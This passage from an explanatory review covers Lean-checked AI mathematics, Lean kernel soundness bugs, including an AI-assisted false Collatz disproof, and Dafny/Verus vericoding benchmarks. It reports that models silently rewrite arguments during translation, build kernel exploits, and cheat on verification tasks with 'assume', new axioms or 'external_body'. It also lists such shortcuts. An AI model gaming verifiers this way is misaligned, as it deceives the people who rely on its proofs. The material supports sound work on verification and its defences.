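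Neither organization appears to have issued such a certificate for OpenAI's files. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report from early December, also says that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence. The difference needn't mean that anyone doubts the proof, since a short statement already in Mathlib is much easier to certify than one that depends on definitions of a fluid, a force and a solution. Still, three months after the announcement, outside confirmation that OpenAI's Lean theorem is Clay's statement C was weaker than the same kind of confirmation for the Riemann hypothesis after one day.

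### When Lean proves the theorem another way

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept for the sake of argument that the formal statement is right, but they object to treating the Lean proof as a check on the 165-page paper. A model that formalizes a written argument keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing in this process checks whether the code follows the written argument. A faithful translation of a wrong step will fail, so the process favors replacing that step.

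Their first example is about the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. The claim about the factors is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, as code that compiles. The model found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. In Lean, the repaired argument can look like this:

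```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the correct factorization, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, confirms it. `ring` would have failed on the original factorization. A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so their product isn't negative either. A reader who knows only that the theorem "has been verified in Lean" could easily take this as support for the written proof, which is still wrong.

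A model can also change a correct argument when translating it into Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors gave the model a valid proof that, for a symmetric matrix A of real numbers, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped that step and instead used the fact that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

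Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files differs from the paper. One concerns an operation that undoes a derivative along a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments split the function into waves and add up their contributions. In two dimensions, such a sum converges if the contributions shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. Four extra derivatives give four powers of decay and the operation removes one, which leaves three, enough for the sum to converge. The Lean proof reuses a general lemma that requires four powers, so it uses a fifth extra derivative.

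This difference doesn't seem to affect the final theorem. The functions have derivatives of every order, so a fifth derivative always exists, and Lean has checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker bound. The paper's reasoning at this step also seems sound. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound can't cite the Lean files as verification of it.

The second difference between the paper and the Lean files is larger. In the lemma showing that the flow is unique, they use different inequalities, with different proofs, to bound the effect of the pressure. The Lean bound contains an extra quantity, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

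Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim to have found an error in OpenAI's paper, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The Lean proof is the obvious reply to their objection, and it is sufficient for anyone who only wants to know whether C is true. Even if every page of the written proof were wrong, C would still follow from the Lean proof, provided that the definitions match Clay's and the kernel checked the proof correctly. Aristotle's proof for Erdős problem 650 had already shown this on a smaller scale.

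The objection matters more to mathematicians who hope to learn from the proof, because the methods and intermediate results they want to use elsewhere are in the paper. Clay also requires publication and general acceptance, which presumably means that people will judge the written argument. For these purposes, the paper needs the same refereeing as any other.

Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that faithful translation is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. This result concerns all possible mathematical texts, including ones constructed to be ambiguous. A person can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, as the three authors did. They rightly note that such comparisons are slow, and that having a model translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the work, because someone must then check that translation.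 The alternative is to discard the original argument and publish a new one based on the Lean proof, as happened with the problem 650 paper.

### How often a translator repairs mistakes

Two examples can't show how common such changes are. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measure this in *LeanSide*, though on much easier mathematics. LeanSide is a teaching tool for undergraduates that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and explains the outcome in ordinary language. Silently repairing a student's errors would defeat its purpose, so the developers instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it is wrong. They also had one part of the system write the claims and another prove them, to keep the proof search from changing what the student had said.

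In 23 sessions with students on a linear algebra course, experts compared the students' steps with the tool's translations. They judged that the tool had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). It was therefore roughly ten times as likely to change the meaning of a step that contained a mistake, and those are the steps where a student needs a faithful translation.

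Guo and colleagues traced 12 of the unfaithful cases to student mistakes that kept the statement itself from compiling in Lean. A student might forget to transpose a matrix, for example, and so multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. The system kept revising such statements until they compiled, which meant correcting the mistake. In other cases, a student wrote something vague and the system turned it into a stronger claim.

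These figures don't transfer directly to OpenAI's paper, because the students wrote short exercises, LeanSide uses fast models that reason less well, and the sample of incorrect steps is small. But the cause is the same one that Bastounis and his co-authors describe, and it persisted in a system whose developers were trying to prevent it. LeanSide also showed students an English version of each translated step, and the students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful ones. This suggests that people can often spot a changed claim when they see it next to the original. The same comparison is possible for a long research paper, but it would take far more time and expertise.

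### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They cover geometry, algebra, number theory, logic and theoretical computer science, and some claim only partial solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model had tackled thousands of questions, so the manuscripts are a selection of its successes. OpenAI also released figures on how many problems it had attempted. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro.

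Many, but far from all, of the results came with Lean proofs. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. This is the best available estimate of the share without a complete Lean proof, although "full verification" might include other checks. In its announcement, OpenAI said the results were at different stages of verification and warned that those without a formalization could contain errors.

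The share of manuscripts that are formally verified varies between subjects. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

The warning about errors soon proved justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit. It also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify hypotheses and dependencies, and update a citation. By mid-October, press accounts still gave the same totals. They are a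 minimum, because they cover only about a week and nobody could have reviewed hundreds of research manuscripts in that time.

Lean would have rejected the faulty step before the other two manuscripts could build on it. Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised one error had affected several manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. That order would have been sensible and easy to follow, since the company was still adding formalizations and could have released each remaining manuscript when its formalization was ready.

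Even for the results that have Lean proofs, readers have to compare each formal statement with the manuscript. A manuscript can have a sign error in its text although the Lean proof of its theorem is valid.

The Lean proofs aren't an easy substitute for the text either. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, analyzed 96 Lean projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Good intermediate claims shorten a proof because the author can prove something once and use it repeatedly. But 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's projects were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The extra length doesn't make a proof less valid, but it gives a human reader more to get through and obscures which steps matter.

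## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Lean's check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes the theorem only if Lean's kernel was right to accept the proof, and the kernel can be wrong. On 25 July 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, a defect that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. People and AI models found several such bugs in Lean that summer.

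The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually produces 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture in nearly a century. A valid disproof would have to show that some starting number never reaches 1. Kumar's file showed only that Lean had a bug, so the conjecture remains open.

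### Two bugs in one week

Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof. A proof of `False` could be used to prove any other statement. People therefore usually try to demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of `False` that needs no assumptions.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean FRO's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That release fixed the bug on 22 July. The kernel had failed to check that certain hidden definitions contained no undefined variables. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this. A metaprogram is a Lean program that constructs definitions or proofs while a file is being built. Every tactic is a metaprogram, so users can't simply ban them. The Lean FRO played down the bug because such a metaprogram already had more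 direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Kumar's file appeared three days later and used a different bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it as Lean 4.32.2 the same day. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian quotes much of the developers' account of what went wrong.

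The fault was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive types are "nested", like this type of trees, in which each tree holds a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (branches : List Tree) : Tree
```

Such definitions may also use types with "phantom" parameters, which must be supplied but aren't used to build anything. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the kernel's treatment of nested types with these parameters as incomplete. The type checker did not check the arguments supplied for them, and a type error there could lead to a proof of `False`.

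The rules of Lean's logic forbid the definition that the kernel accepted, so the fault was in the kernel and not in the logic. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have rejected the definition. Only a metaprogram that sent it straight to the kernel could avoid that check, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean was unlikely to run into the bug.

### Why the second kernel accepted it too

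A second kernel is supposed to catch this kind of mistake. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, and it checked the place that the official kernel skipped. But nanoda had its own bug in an unrelated check, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the AI-assisted proof put in that place.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file passed only a week-old version of nanoda. Anyone who ran the newest version on the day Kumar published the file should have seen the two kernels give different results.

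Kumar believes it was a coincidence that both bugs came to light at the same time, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that the timing coincided because models strong enough to find the bugs had just become available.

The security researcher Brossard (2026) concluded in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that independent rechecking "was not sufficient" against this flaw. Lean's developers concluded that rechecking still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two kernels, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The developers have the stronger argument for the July case, but it depends on the kernels having different bugs, and in August the same bug was found in both.

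### The bugs that followed

The false Collatz disproof prompted closer scrutiny of the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Most of the others tighten checks that had no known exploit.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published on 21 August, describes two more soundness bugs. In one, the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition could return "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed. Nanoda also accepted the resulting bogus proof. The official kernel contained a second copy of the faulty test, which the developers had to correct separately.

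The other bug came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and combined those results, so whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on what it had compared earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits, both of which Nanoda rejected.

The August release also dealt with faults in software that the kernel relies on. One was in how Lean's runtime manages memory, and others were in old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. These faults could have led the kernel to accept a false proof even if its own logic had no errors.

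A September bug was in one of Lean's low-level functions for cutting up text. The security company Trail of Bits found it while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. The company stresses that this is not a kernel soundness bug, but it would still have fooled a reader who trusts the check marks in the editor. The fix went into a test version of the next release, 4.34.0.

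### Which checks would have caught which bug

Listing the axioms a theorem uses is the easiest precaution, but it doesn't help against a kernel bug, because a false proof that exploits the bug doesn't need an axiom. Brossard used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

The next precaution is to recheck the finished proof in a separate process, where the author's metaprograms can't interfere with the kernel. This stops attacks like the one Hulin found. Brossard's proof still passed, because the official rechecking tool uses the same kernel and so had the same bug.

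Comparator and SafeVerify also compare the submitted theorem with a trusted copy. This catches a generator that has changed the statement or a definition it depends on, which is much easier than breaking a kernel. But a user who ran Comparator with only the official kernel was still exposed to the Collatz bug, because the kernel could accept a bogus proof of a correctly stated theorem.

That leaves independent kernels, and the bugs of July and August show how much depends on which one a user picks:

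| Fixed | What went wrong | What would have stopped it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Undefined variables in hidden definitions | Comparator | Lean's own check while building the file |
| 28 July | Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz file) | An up-to-date nanoda | Axiom list, separate process, Comparator with the official kernel alone, lean4lean |
| 10 August | Failure to recognise some descriptions of the type of propositions | Nanoda | Comparator with the official kernel alone |
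| 21 August | Faulty test for propositions | Probably lean4lean | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Equality results that depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda | The official kernel |
| 21 August | Memory fault in Lean's runtime | Nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime | The official kernel |

Lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean itself, shared the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean FRO believes that lean4lean does not have the proposition bug found in nanoda. So neither lean4lean nor nanoda alone would have stopped every false proof in the table, but running current versions of both probably would have.

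### More kernels, smaller kernels or verified kernels

Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as writing that such bugs are "going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting kernels. His organisation, Lean FRO, wants many kernels, so that a false proof must get past all of them. It lists nanobruijn, another Rust kernel, alongside nanoda and lean4lean, and invites anyone to build more. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing kernels against each other, opened in April 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*. After the Collatz affair, Lean FRO promised to invest in hardening, testing and further independent implementations.

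This policy is sensible and worked for most of the bugs above, but the kernels are not fully independent. Developers who want their kernel to accept the same proofs as the official one naturally study it, and they can copy a mistake or make the same one themselves.

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, would prefer kernels with less code to attack. His Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* opens with the mock-sensational news that somebody had refuted the Collatz conjecture, and he then concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He objects that systems that keep complete proofs as objects, as Lean does, tend to build a great deal into their kernels. Lean's kernel handles inductive types and recursive functions directly. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines, according to *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*,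 and builds these features from simpler parts outside the kernel. A mistake in that outside code normally makes the construction fail rather than produce a false theorem.

The record supports much of Paulson's view. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, and several of the August fixes also concerned inductive types. However, a smaller kernel would not have removed the memory fault. It also has a drawback, because Lean's kernel can evaluate a function directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of a long calculation by logical rules. As a partial compromise, Breitner has built a tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that another program can check them. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

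Kumar's answer is to prove the checker correct. He co-wrote *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, which proves that the logic behind HOL Light is sound and presents a verified kernel for it. The kernel is written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so the guarantee can extend to the machine code. Later work produced Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Kumar's company uses Candle, so he had a commercial reason to discredit Lean, but the bug was real.

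A proof about a checker must itself be checked, here by HOL4, which is also unverified. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a perfect solution, since no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. People can prove its consistency in a stronger system, but then they have to trust that system. Verification would still be a large improvement, because it would remove ordinary programming errors like the missing check in July, which are the kind the models have been finding.

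Lean has no such kernel yet. Lean4lean's developers are trying to verify theirs, but nested inductive types, where Kumar's file exposed a gap, are among the last parts still to be done.

### A bet on the next false proof

Anyone who read Kumar's file could tell that the proof was a cheat, and the community diagnosed it within three days. Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether a subtler case will appear within a year. To qualify, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean users must look at it and discuss it, and the flaw must still take at least 48 hours to discover.

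The one who expects this points out that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained on rewards tend to cheat. He doubts that OpenAI's researchers deliberately looked for every bug they reported. Some may have surfaced because a model exploited them during training.

His opponent, who writes metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more kernel bugs but thinks people will spot the next false proof quickly. Comparator exports a proof as a plain data file, which can't run code, so experts can safely examine it. Exploits also break easily. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He worries more about an AI model hiding an exploit in an enormous proof.

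The bet also covers flawed theorem statements, and the first man seems more likely to win with one of those. No kernel would catch a subtle mistake in the trusted statement. 48 hours isn't long, given how many mistakes survived expert review in the *Annals* collection.

### Old proofs and new kernels

Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs on a corrected kernel, in case any had relied on the soundness bug. He argued that if someone had used Lean to certify avionics software under DO-178C, the evidence would lose its basis until they rechecked the proofs. He was wrong that no stable release contained the fix, because Lean 4.32.2 had come out with it five days earlier. He also noticed that the bug had no CVE number, which security teams use to track known faults, so an organisation that watches only CVE lists could have missed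 it.

In its notes for 21 August, the Lean FRO encourages everyone to upgrade but doesn't mention older proofs. No general recheck appears to have followed. Mathlib is rechecked routinely because its maintainers move it to new versions of Lean and rebuild it. A finished research project usually isn't, because its authors keep it on one version of Lean so that others can reproduce the result, which also preserves that version's bugs. Google DeepMind, for instance, published the AlphaProof Nexus proofs in May, two months before the first of these fixes.

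There is little reason to suspect those proofs in particular. The known exploits needed unusual code, written deliberately, and nobody has reported finding any in an earlier accepted result. Still, a model trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs could produce such code without anyone intending it, and rechecking a proof with a corrected kernel takes very little effort compared with finding the proof.

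### What "checked by Lean" should include

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the response is an example of careful checking after that summer. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people built the library independently and obtained the same exported proof. They then ran the checkers on this export, which kept any malicious code in the source files from affecting the checks. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that several independent checkers accepted the whole export and that lean4lean passed all 175,187 modules. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log. According to his update of 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the full export, although every module had compiled without errors.

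Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. August's proposition bug was present in more than one, which is a good reason to use more than two versions. Sutherland's log shows which checks had finished and which had not, so it is more useful than the Lean FRO's declaration of "full confidence".

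Smaller results need the same information in a shorter form. In February, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) proposed a registry that automatically runs SafeVerify and Comparator on AI-generated proofs and lets experts sign off on the statements. Kim Morrison launched a similar registry, Palomar, in August. Terence Tao announced it in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, and wrote that people who don't know Lean well find it hard to tell whether a collection of Lean files proves what its author claims. Palomar's submission template puts the statement in a short file for people to read, separate from the proof, and includes the settings for Comparator.

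Anyone who announces that Lean has checked a proof should therefore give the version of Lean, the axioms used, the name and version of every other checker, and the date. A label for Kumar's file might have read: "Accepted on 25 July 2026 by Lean 4.32.1 and by a week-old version of nanoda, with no added axioms." That could all have been true even though the disproof was false. But a reader who saw the label a few days later, after the release of Lean 4.32.2, would have known to run the check again.

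## Dafny and Verus code written to a given specification

In vericoding, an AI model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. Most of this work uses Dafny or Verus, which rely on an SMT solver, whereas Lean relies on its kernel. Someone else sets the specification in advance, so the model can't make the task easier by weakening it unless it can edit that part of the file.

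### How Dafny checks a loop

This Dafny program finds the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
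    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, so the caller must supply an array with at least one element. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. Here, m must be at least as large as every element and must itself be an element. If the specification didn't require m to be in the array, a program could pass by returning the sum of the elements' absolute values.

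The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. A loop invariant is a statement that holds when the loop starts and again after every pass. Dafny can't run the loop on every possible array, so it uses the invariants to derive verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. For this loop they amount to three claims:

- **Start:** if the array isn't empty, the invariants hold when m is a[0] and i is 1.
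- **Each pass:** if the invariants hold and i is less than the array's length, they still hold after one more pass.
- **End:** if the invariants hold and i has reached the array's length, both postconditions hold.

This is a proof by induction, so it works for arrays of any length. For example, the invariant that m is at least as large as everything seen so far gives this condition for each pass, where n is the length and m′ is the new value of m:

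If a[k] ≤ m for every k < i, and i < n, and m′ is the larger of m and a[i], then a[k] ≤ m′ for every k < i + 1.

Two further conditions are that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. The loop ends because n − i shrinks with every pass. Dafny passes all the conditions to Z3 and rejects the program if Z3 finds values that violate one of them or stops without an answer.

### Repairing a missing invariant

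If a model leaves out the invariant that m is at least as large as everything seen so far, Dafny rejects the program even though it still finds the maximum. The remaining invariants establish only that, at the end, i equals the array's length and m is one of the elements. The array [1, 9] with m = 1 satisfies both and violates the postcondition. The loop would never produce that result, but the remaining invariants don't rule it out.

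A model usually repairs such a proof by reading the error message and trying again, but the message may not help much. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Verus program that also finds a maximum. Verus reported that an invariant did not hold at the end of the loop body, without explaining why. It had turned the proof into a 7,083-line query, for which Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. The log described an array of 1,681 elements with most of their values missing. Verus's developers have decided to stop supporting such counterexamples because the values can mislead users.

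The researchers' system, ExVerus, has the language model write a much smaller query. In this case the query was about an array of only two elements, and Z3 produced a readable counterexample: the array [−1, −1], with i at 1 and a current maximum of 0. In the Dafny program above, the invariant that m is one of the elements excludes this state, because 0 isn't in the array.

ExVerus next has the model judge whether the program could ever reach the state in the counterexample. If so, the invariant is false and the model replaces it; if not, the invariant is too weak and the model strengthens it. The model writes several candidate repairs, and for invariant errors ExVerus picks the one that excludes the most counterexamples. ExVerus repeats this for up to ten rounds. A wrong counterexample can only waste a round, because Verus still checks the result.

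With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus proved 88% of the 146 small programs in the VerusBench collection. A simple loop that returns Verus's error messages to the model proved 84%. On 68 harder programs, ExVerus proved 41% and the loop 29%. The paper emphasises larger gains over an earlier system, AutoVerus, but the loop is the fairer comparison because AutoVerus was built for a now-obsolete version of Verus.

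### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues present a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which they describe as the largest of its kind. In one task, a model must write code that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and prove that the code meets the specification. The specification requires the output to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

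The headline success rates with off-the-shelf models are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. They count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The best single models did considerably worse:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
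| Left after quality checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

Some specifications came from existing collections of verified programs, from which the researchers deleted the code and proofs. Others had to be formalized from programming exercises written in English or from the documentation for NumPy, a Python numerical library. AI models then translated tasks between the three languages. About half the benchmark, 6,174 tasks, is new or translated.

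To catch faulty specifications, the researchers discarded translations that didn't compile or failed other quality checks. They also used an AI judge to compare each translation with its source and check for lost conditions or a postcondition replaced by `true`, which any program satisfies. People inspected a random sample and found a few specifications with trivial solutions.

To prevent cheating, the researchers let the models fill in only marked gaps in each file, so they couldn't change the specification. A script then searched the answers for known tricks. The simplest is to write `assume(false)`, which works like `sorry` in Lean. Another is to call a function that the specification uses to define the right answer. In Dafny and Verus, such functions can be marked as "ghost", meaning they exist only for the proof and compiled code can't call them. The researchers also expected a model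 to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would erase the specification in between, but no model did.

These filters miss some faults. The researchers inspected a small random sample of successful answers and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The verifier correctly accepted those answers, but roughly a quarter of them solved a different problem from the one intended.

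### Why the three rates don't rank the languages

The tasks differ, so these rates don't establish that Dafny is three times better than Lean for AI-written code. Dafny's `int` type has no upper or lower limit, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, and Verus requires a proof that no calculation goes out of range. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) shows a function that computes 2ʷ − 1 for w between 32 and 52, using 64-bit integers that can't be negative. The proof includes a hint that 2ʷ is greater than 1, to show that the subtraction can't go below zero. The same calculation with Dafny's `int` wouldn't need that hint.

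The Lean figure depends on which tasks are counted. It excludes 4,006 Lean tasks that the researchers reported separately because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. Of those, 42% were solved by at least one model. The figure includes 603 tasks based on NumPy that use a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and under 8% of these were solved by at least one model. Without the NumPy tasks, the Lean rate would be about 33%.

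Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training explains some of the gap. Verus is newer than Dafny, so there is less Verus code to learn from, and models have used Lean mostly for mathematics. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, but these models received Lean's response only five times per task. *AlgoVeri* (2026) is better suited to comparing the three languages because it aligns tasks on classical algorithms across them.

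### Adding proofs to finished code

DafnyBench, an older collection of 782 programs, is an easier test because the code and specification are already written, and the model adds only the hints that Dafny needs, such as invariants. The best model proved 68% of the programs in June 2024. In the 2025 tests by Bursuc and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, proved 89%. In those tests, 96% of the programs were proved by at least one of nine models, but comparing that figure with the 68% exaggerates the progress, because the 68% is for a single model.

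When the researchers also removed the code to make vericoding tasks from DafnyBench, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67%. The researchers split large files and dropped some tasks, so the two sets aren't identical, but the difference in results is in the expected direction. A model that writes the code can choose a version that is easy to prove, but it can also get the code wrong. *P³* (2026) therefore lists DafnyBench as "proof only" and the vericoding benchmark as "code + proof". Most of the newer Verus results are also proof only.

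The most impressive of these results come from VeruSAGE-Bench, which has 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. People wrote the code and the specifications. An average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 in VerusBench. Using a general coding agent that could run Verus any number of times, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81%, GPT-5 50% and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini 17%. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the 157 tasks from an operating system whose code wasn't yet public.

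Sonnet 4.5 found many of its mistakes by running Verus. It wrote a correct proof on its first attempt for only 3% of the tasks and ran Verus about ten times per task on average.

The 44% and 94% success rates with Verus aren't directly comparable, because the vericoding benchmark tested older models, asked for code as well as proofs, and allowed only five attempts. In 460 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, the model can also use lemmas from the original human-written proof without proving them. Without those lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost was $52. On the hardest project, software that manages computer clusters, it proved 41% at $96 per task. The newest model in the comparison dates from November 2025, so current models may well do better.

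Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 proofs that the operating system's developers hadn't finished, and it completed 33. Five of the lemmas first needed their specifications corrected. According to one, removing the first element of a sequence leaves no copies of that element in the rest. After several failed attempts, the model found the counterexample [1, 1] and added a condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The developers confirmed all five corrections. Failed proofs exposed this false specification, but they wouldn't expose one that is merely too weak.

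When the models had no tool to detect cheating, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. The forbidden shortcuts include `assume`, new axioms, and marking a lemma as `external_body`, which makes Verus accept its statement without checking its proof. When the models could run the detector on their own work, all the rates fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to occur when a model couldn't find a real proof. When Verus reports no errors, someone therefore still has to check for assumptions and compare the specification with the original.

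### Cheaper proofs and larger projects

Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task even with the lemmas, and it failed in one case that cost more than $500. A developer may have to pay again every time someone edits the function. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) aims to lower this cost by training a small model on 6.9 million AI-generated Rust programs, each with a specification and a proof that Verus accepted.

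On 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, with up to 600 attempts each, the small model proved 49% at $0.61 per task, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% at $39.24. Neither used a coding agent, which partly explains why Sonnet 4.5 did worse here than in the earlier test. Each attempt is another chance to find a loophole, so this approach needs strict rules against cheating.

In real projects, a system must also find the relevant code across many files. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51% success rate on tasks set in whole repositories. Its system also verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, an operating system's memory manager. The paper still recommends that people review the generated proofs.

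VeriBench requires more of a model than either kind of task. According to Bursuc and colleagues, each of its 113 tasks gives the model Python code and documentation, and the model must produce a Lean implementation, its specification and unit tests, and then a proof.

### What an accepted program guarantees

If Dafny or Verus accepts a program without hidden assumptions, the code meets its specification on every input that the precondition allows, provided that the verifier, the solver and the translation into executable code are correct. For `Max`, that covers every nonempty array, which testing could not do. Dafny will reject a verified program that might call `Max` on an empty array, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but ordinary code can still pass one to the compiled version.

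The two tools differ somewhat in what else they check:

| Question | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program finish? | Checked by default, but the author can opt out | Checked for proofs. Recent versions also check executable code by default, but the author can opt out |
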